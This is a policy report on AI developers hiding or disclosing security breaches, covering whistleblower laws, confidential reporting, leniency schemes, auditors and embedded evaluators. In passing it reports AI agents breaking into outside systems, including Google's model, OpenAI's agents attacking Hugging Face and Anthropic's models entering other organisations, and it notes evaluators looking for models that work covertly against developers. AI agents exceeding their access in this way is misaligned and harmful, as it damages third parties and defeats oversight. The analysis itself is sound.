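| SB 53 | Employees who manage the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Court order, legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
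| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of the matter through work | Breaches of listed areas of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public as a last resort | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| SEC programme | Any individual | Possible securities violations | The SEC | 10–30% of penalties in cases above $1 million, plus double back pay after retaliation |

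Cease and colleagues call SB 53's whistleblower protections "robust". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. The law's wording supports Winshell on eligibility, because it covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies, but a researcher who hears about a break-in at a staff meeting probably doesn't.

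SB 53 also limits which employee reports it protects. The developer must either have violated SB 53 or pose a danger that meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Theft of research secrets isn't a reportable incident under SB 53, so hiding such a theft doesn't violate the reporting duty, and an employee who exposes it isn't protected on that ground. A false statement in the developer's safety framework would be a violation, so the law would protect an employee who reported it.

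SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors at least quarterly. That could get news of poor security to a board without a researcher having to write to the board directly.

### The federal proposal

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, fits a hidden break-in much better. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any security lapse that could allow someone to acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. The protection would apply even if nobody had been hurt and the company had broken no law. Employees who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if their belief was reasonable. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*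 that whistleblowers would not have to prove a violation.

The definition may not cover cases like OpenAI's. It applies to the theft of an "artificial system" at or near the state of the art, which plainly includes a model, but a training method described in a chat message may not count as a system. The employee would probably have to argue that an intruder who could read the staff chat might also have reached a model.

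Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. An employee with a hypothetical salary of $300,000 who lost two years' pay would receive $1.2 million in back pay, less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Compensatory damages might cover lost shares, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

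Gitau and colleagues identify several other gaps in the bill. It doesn't stop a company from threatening an employee's visa status. It contains no fine for retaliation, so they propose one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. It also gives staff at outside testing firms little protection against the developer whose model they test. For instance, if someone at Irregular had wanted to report the break-ins by Google's model in August 2026, the bill would not have stopped Google from cutting off that person's access. They also object that a worker who reports a public danger must show that the company failed to "appropriately respond", which gives the company an easy defence. That condition doesn't apply to reports of security vulnerabilities.

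The proposal has moved slowly:

- By June 2026 its only recorded progress was referral to a Senate committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.
- That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.
- In late September, Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since.

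Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill in November (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*), and it is unclear whether the whistleblower text survived. The proposal has support from both parties and 22 campaign groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. A separate House draft would also protect whistleblowers, but it would block state laws on model development for three years (Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). If that block covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California could lose some protections while gaining others.

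### Europe, the SEC and the companies' own policies

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people connected to a developer can anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act. The directive has protected reports about the AI Act since August 2026. It also covers data protection and network security, so an employee in Dublin or Paris could try reporting a hidden security breach under any of these laws. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks a matter falls under them is still protected.

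The directive is the only measure in the table that protects some disclosures to the press. An employee can go public if the authorities haven't acted within about three months (six in some cases), if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar right.

In the United States, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Its biggest award, in 2023, was about $279 million. Awards for reporting hidden breaches would usually be much smaller. Of the four companies that settled with the SEC over the SolarWinds attack, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast each paid $1 million or less, too little for a whistleblower to receive an award. Unisys paid $4 million, so an employee who had reported it could have earned $400,000 to $1.2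 million.

Legal 500 notes that the proposed federal act offers no rewards, and points to the False Claims Act as a separate route. That law lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle such a suit, which claimed that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity in federal contracts. The former employee who sued received $2.61 million. An AI developer that made false promises to a federal agency about its security could face the same kind of suit.

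Anthropic's employees gained another protection when its shares began trading. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities violations to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Failing to announce a material breach could be such a violation. However, the law's history suggests that narrow definitions can leave employees unprotected. Gitau and colleagues cite complaints from two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to cover subsidiaries.

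Companies can also promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, let staff report violations of the framework anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Such promises help employees who trust the company, but they help less when someone wants to report that executives are hiding something, because those executives may have a say in whether the company keeps its promises.

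### An employee in April 2023

Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco learns at the April 2023 staff meeting that a hacker has stolen design details and that the company won't tell the FBI or the public. The table below shows which reports she could make with legal protection, first under the rules at the time and then as if each later measure had applied.

| Protection | Board | FBI | Another regulator | Newspaper |
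|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force in April 2023 | Probably for the break-in, doubtful for weak security | Very likely | Probably | No |
| SB 53 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly | Only as a last resort |
| SEC programme | No | No | Only the SEC, if investors were misled | No |

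The FBI would be her safest choice, because hacking is a crime whether or not OpenAI is hiding it. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of law, even if someone other than the employer committed it. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a dental hygienist who lost her job after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. The engineer would be in a similar position, except that the thief came from outside the company.

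Federal law would help her too. Gitau and colleagues describe a law that makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. Only prosecutors can enforce it, so she couldn't use it to get her job back. Another federal law protects people who confidentially reveal trade secrets to officials in order to report a suspected crime. OpenAI would therefore struggle to use its confidentiality agreement against her, although she might not know that without a lawyer.

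Telling OpenAI's directors about the break-in would achieve little, because the company had already told them. The California Supreme Court ruled in May 2023 that state law can protect a report even when the recipient already knows about the problem. It would be more useful to tell directors that the company's security was still weak, as Aschenbrenner says he later did. But weak security isn't necessarily illegal, so California law might not protect that message. The proposed federal act would protect it, as long as a court agreed that directors count as people with authority to deal with the problem.

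She could also go to a regulator, but would struggle to find a suitable one. The FTC deals with harm to consumers, and OpenAI's executives reportedly believed that no customer data had been stolen. The SEC could act if OpenAI had misled people buying its shares, but she would need a reason to think it had, and none has become public.

None of these American laws would clearly protect her if she went to a newspaper. Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't help her even at a listed company, because in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a reporter. Anonymity would be her main defence. California law protects journalists from contempt of court for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't prevent an employer from searching its own records. According to thezvi's summary of Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI had a team go through all his communications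 before it fired him.

### Does whistleblowing work?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. The media and industry regulators each accounted for about 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Employees therefore exposed more cases than any one group whose job was to catch fraud, but most cases came to light in other ways.

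Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where the government is a big customer and whistleblowers can earn rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, for instance because more staff see the false bills. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

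Later research suggests that rewards also deter wrongdoing. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed to the SEC's rewards with companies that state laws had already exposed to similar ones. It estimates that the SEC's rewards reduced accounting fraud by 12–22%. Internal channels also seem useful. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines nearly two million internal reports and finds that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This may be partly because companies with active hotlines were already well run.

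Accounting fraud is illegal, so an exposed company pays a penalty and the whistleblower can receive a share. A company that hides a theft of AI secrets owes no penalty if it had no duty to disclose the theft and misled nobody, which leaves nothing to share. Whistleblower rewards would therefore probably have done nothing for our engineer in 2023. They could do more at Anthropic now that it has to announce material breaches.

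### False and harmful reports

A false report of a cover-up can do a company great harm, as happened at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti. In December 2020 a senior developer, Nickolas Sharp, secretly used his own access to copy the company's data, then demanded a ransom of nearly $2 million while working on the team investigating the theft. After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he posed as an anonymous whistleblower and told the press that Ubiquiti was covering up a catastrophic breach. Its shares fell by about 20%, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. Sharp pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

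The press could not easily check Sharp's story, because he was an insider and there had been a real breach. A false report about an AI developer could do far more financial damage, given how highly these companies are valued. A dishonest employee could bet against the company's shares before calling a reporter. Sending reports to officials first reduces this danger, because they can demand logs and question witnesses in private, but it also makes the public less likely to hear about a true report.

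Officials receive plenty of poor reports too. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It rewarded 47 people that year. An unrewarded tip isn't necessarily false, and the SEC can filter out prolific complainers, but a small office receiving reports about AI could find this harder. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) argue in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that rewards can still work well if courts are reasonably accurate and punish people who lie.

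### Would companies just tell fewer people?

A company that fears its employees will reveal a breach can stop telling them about breaches. Suppose, again with invented figures, that new protections raised each employee's annual chance of revealing a breach from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within a year before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 92% |
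| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

If the company still told all 500 people, it would almost certainly be exposed. If it told only 20, the chance of exposure would be 10%, much lower than before the protections existed. The protections would make exposure less likely whenever they led the company to tell fewer than about 100 people.

The real effect could be worse, because a source is easier to identify among 20 people than among 500. The smaller group would probably also include the executives and engineers whom the breach embarrassed most. But people asked to keep a secret by the company may feel more responsible than people who only sat in the audience. After the conviction of Uber's security chief, they also have reason to worry about the consequences of helping to hide a crime.

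Secrecy also makes the breach harder to deal with, because staff who don't know about an intruder can't take precautions. A company that told only 20 people might avoid some embarrassment but suffer a second theft. This risk is probably the main reason to doubt that most developers would restrict the news so tightly.

There seems to be no direct evidence that whistleblower laws have led an AI developer to tell fewer people about breaches. OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, but it had an obvious reason to do that after two outside groups had read its internal material. The restrictions still leave fewer employees able to notice or report a later theft, and a regulator could hardly ask OpenAI to loosen them.

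## When is silence justified, and what could make early reporting the better choice?

A developer can have good reasons to keep a breach from the public for a few weeks, and occasionally for a few months. Good reasons to keep it from the police, or from a regulator that can hold the report in confidence, are much harder to find.

### Reasons to wait

If an intruder got in through a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, announcing the breach would send other attackers looking for the flaw, and even a vague announcement would narrow their search. If many companies use the same software, as in Cathedral's entry to Anthropic, the announcement would endanger them too. This justifies silence until someone repairs the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, but only seven if attackers are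 already using it. A breach is closer to the second case, because somebody has already used the flaw at least once.

Defenders may also want to watch an intruder before removing him, because he can return through any back door they haven't found. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found Russian hackers in the network of the Democratic National Committee, spent about a month preparing, and removed them over a single weekend in June. The public learned of the breach within days. The same reason can justify keeping the breach from most of the staff as well as the public. If OpenAI had posted a warning on its staff forum while the 2023 hacker was still reading it, the warning would have alerted him.

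An announcement can also spoil a police investigation. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It told the FBI, and the Justice Department twice agreed that a delay was warranted. AT&T announced the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it, by which time the police had caught at least one suspect. That is a long time to leave customers uninformed, but AT&T could only justify it because it had gone to the authorities. (The SEC's rule for listed companies normally limits such delays to 120 days in total.)

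Early findings are often wrong, as when Fireworks AI told Notion that only test data was involved. If the first notice overstates a breach, customers replace keys unnecessarily. Understating it is worse, because customers relax. A company can reasonably take a few days to find out what happened before it tells the public. A regulator needs less protection from mistakes. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers cloud providers and other important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. These stages evidently allow for an incomplete first report.

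Finally, too many trivial notices can hide the serious ones. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the British data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week about breaches. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that roughly a third turned out not to need reporting. Nobody benefits if a developer announces every failed phishing email. But the developer decides which breaches are trivial, and it has an incentive to classify them that way. Sending a regulator a monthly list of minor incidents would let the regulator check those decisions.

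| Reason | Who may have to wait | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is still open | The public, and customers who can do nothing about it | Someone repairs it |
| Defenders are watching the intruder | The public and most staff | They remove him |
| The police are investigating | The public, and anyone who might warn the suspect | An arrest, or a date set by the authorities |
| The facts are uncertain | The public | A few days |
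| There are too many notices | The public | Permanently, if the breach really is trivial |

None of these is a reason to keep the news from the FBI. There are other, reasonable arguments for doing so. Officials leak, and governments get hacked. In January 2024, intruders broke into a system at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that held security assessments of chemical plants. Prosecutors can also use a company's report against it. But a company can reduce these risks by leaving the technical details of an unfixed flaw out of its first report and by choosing an agency it trusts. The risk of prosecution matters to the company, but it doesn't make the theft any less important to anyone else.

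The two reasons OpenAI's executives reportedly gave in 2023 are not in the table. OpenAI might also have wanted to protect an investigation, but it reportedly hadn't asked the FBI for one.

### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, OpenAI's April 2023 staff meeting about its security breach informed only its own employees.

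The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over the reports the following year, because pilots were more likely to trust an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes information others can learn from. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

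Pilots, controllers and others have filed about two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and collision warning systems have improved too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Denmark offers a cleaner comparison, because it passed a law in 2001 that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. According to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), controllers then filed more than 900 reports in a year, compared with about 15 before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to 40 or 50. Most of these incidents had presumably been happening before the law without anyone reporting them.

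Whether confidential reporting could work for AI developers may depend partly on how likely the news is to get out. In the earlier example, announcing a breach costs $100 million, while silence costs about $45 million on average if the chance of exposure is 30%. Suppose a confidential report costs $2 million in legal fees and staff time. If the news gets out anyway, the company also loses the $100 million that an announcement would have cost, but no more, since nobody can accuse it of hiding the breach from the authorities. Reporting is then cheaper than silence if the chance of the news getting out is below about 43%. But if the company's chance of exposure under silence were only 10%, silence would cost about $15 million, and reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of the news getting out stayed below 13%. An agency that added four percentage points to the original 10% risk would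 therefore deter the company from reporting.

A 2022 federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, already provides some of the necessary protection. It exempts reports from freedom of information requests, bars lawsuits over the reports themselves, and restricts regulators' use of them against the company. Whether it covers a particular AI developer depends on the act's implementing rules. A similar clause in state law might have kept OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control out of California's complaint.

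It would also have kept that number from the public. This is the main weakness of confidential reporting, and no design can remove it entirely. If the regulator promised to publish every report after six months, the developer would still lose its $100 million, and silence would again look cheaper. Removing the reporter's name works in aviation because there are thousands of pilots, but there are so few leading AI developers that journalists could probably identify an anonymous one within a day. From January 2027, California has to publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported under SB 53, without identifying details, but the law defines incidents so narrowly that the summary may contain very little.

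A confidential report would still bring the most urgent benefits, because the police could look for the thief and an agency could warn other developers. But customers, investors and voters would have to rely on the agency to act on what it knew, with little way of knowing whether it had.

### Leniency for companies that own up

A regulator can also reduce the fine for a company that reports its own breach, and this need not excuse carelessness. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can set the discount so that a careless company pays as much on average as before.

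With the earlier fine of $1.2 billion and a 30% chance of exposure, a developer that hides a breach expects to lose 0.3 × ($150 million + $1.2 billion) = $405 million. Announcing the breach costs it $100 million, so it will report if the reduced fine is below $305 million, a discount of about 75%. If the fine is just under that amount, the developer loses about $405 million either way, so it has as much reason as before to prevent the breach. The discount has to be larger when exposure is less likely. If the chance is only 10%, the reduced fine has to be below $35 million, a 97% discount.

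Offers of leniency also work only if there is a fine to waive. Most of the AI laws impose no fine on a developer whose research secrets are stolen, so an American developer would gain little from such an offer.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has for decades reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it within 60. If the company found the violation by chance, the agency reduces that part by 75% instead. The larger reduction rewards companies for looking, which matters for AI developers because they could otherwise avoid penalties by not searching their logs. Repeat offenders and companies that have caused serious harm don't qualify, and the agency can still recover whatever a company saved by breaking the rules.

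Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's study of the scheme, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that companies were more likely to confess if the authorities had recently inspected or penalised them, or had offered them immunity. This suggests that leniency works best when companies also expect to be caught. Their later study of the scheme, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that confessed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, though this may partly reflect which companies chose to confess.

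*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbour for auditors and outside researchers who test a developer in good faith. It would protect them from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, but would not protect a developer that reports its own breach. Auditors and researchers would have to follow published rules, responsibly report what they find, and not take or misuse sensitive information. Anyone who broke other laws would lose the protection. Because the protection would be conditional, researchers might have to show afterwards that they had met the conditions. The paper also warns against a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is held responsible for harm.

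A safe harbour like this could make hidden breaches more likely to come out, and companies can offer much of it in their own contracts without waiting for a law. But its conditions leave much open to dispute. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of its testing programme, and if that is true, the safe harbour might not have covered Cathedral.

### Auditors

An outside auditor can make a hidden breach more likely to be discovered without any employee having to take a risk. In the earlier example, disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment when the chance of exposure reaches about 66%. If that chance is 30% without an auditor, adding an auditor with a 52% chance of finding the breach and making it public would raise it to that level.

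Few audits are that good at present. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four levels:

| Level | Length | Could it find a deliberately hidden breach? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Not if the company has hidden it carefully for a long time | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Usually | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Almost always | Several million dollars a year |

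The paper described level 1 as the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With heavy investment, according to the paper, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Several of its contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. However, their account of what cheap audits miss does little to promote the product.

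The table may be too pessimistic about a case like OpenAI's in 2023. Several hundred employees knew about that break-in, so an auditor who could ask any of them about break-ins that year would have had a good chance of learning about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions as well. They also say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. That would help with the problem in Dye's model, where a company with something to hide can pass for one with nothing to report.

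### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has done more to keep that promise. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can tell the public that it removed something and whether it agreed with the removal.

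Those exceptions could cover breaches, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation, partly so that the findings will be privileged, and the secrets a thief wants may well concern architecture. If the exceptions apply only to publication, METR could still report that a break-in had happened. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the same three categories as information employees can't share with METR at all. If that is right, METR might never hear of a break-in that the lawyers had handled.

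Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that they would spend most of their capacity "just keeping up" with the company's documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both sell security services, but Krell's objection is hard to dismiss. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents because they had to. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

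OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. The assignments are narrow:

- Apollo Research has four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
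- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the evaluators has the job of looking for intruders or checking whether OpenAI reports the breaches it finds. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that their access falls well short of what Sam Altman had pledged. They can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An evaluator with the same access as employees in April 2023 could have learned of the breach at the all-hands meeting.

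The companies have reason to be careful with outside evaluators. An evaluator who knows how a model works could take that knowledge to a competitor, and each person given access adds an account that a thief could steal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the developers had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. The ban seems reasonable, but the monitoring would discourage any employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a hidden breach.

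### Bug bounties and victims

Many AI companies offer no bug bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established way to report a security flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model developers were among the more likely to specify which AI flaws they wanted reported, so the leading ones probably do better than these averages.

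A researcher who finds a vulnerability through a bug bounty usually can't tell whether anyone has already exploited it. The company can if it checks its logs, but it then has the same choice about whether to tell anyone. Government testers have a similar limitation. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI disclosed them two months later in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The delay makes sense because the flaws needed fixing, and the company could present the disclosure as a story of cooperation, which would have been much less flattering if it had included a report that someone had already exploited the flaws.

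Victims have more freedom to speak. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and no contract stopped it. But victims can only report attacks they notice, and two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. When someone steals a developer's research, the developer is the victim, so there may be no one else to report the theft.

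Outsiders sometimes know about a breach even if the developer stays silent. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first learned of them from outsiders. These were police, security firms and, in some cases, attackers demanding a ransom. They generally told the victim rather than the public, so a developer could still keep the breach secret, but it would know that others knew too.

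### Who pays, and what developers have done so far

Auditors who depend on a developer for money or access have a reason not to embarrass it. Anthropic is paying for the work of Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

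An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when the regulator changed the rules for a random selection of factories. It assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the change in payment. The auditors were also measuring smoke, which is easier to recheck than a company's account of who has been in its network.

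Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and an industry levy as other possible sources of money, without choosing among them. A levy would most resemble the Gujarat scheme. At a few million dollars a year for each developer, it would be a tiny fraction of what these companies spend on computing.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, leaves the choice between silence and reporting to the companies. It is a self-regulatory agreement, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for some of the promises, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

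| Measure | Who | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access close to an employee's | Anthropic, with METR | Started in October |
| The same | OpenAI | Promised in September; narrower projects agreed in November |
| Bug bounties | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Running |
| External auditor for model safety | All six signatories | Promised by 31 December 2026 |
| Review by an independent board committee | All six signatories | Aim is 31 January 2027 |

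The auditors' task under the accord is to monitor the safety of models, and the accompanying internal controls are meant to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. This could reveal break-ins by the developers' own agents, but it would do little about a human intruder who copied a developer's research. Of the arrangements in the table, METR's at Anthropic looks the most likely to uncover such a theft, provided that "incidents" includes break-ins by outsiders and the company's lawyers don't withhold the file.
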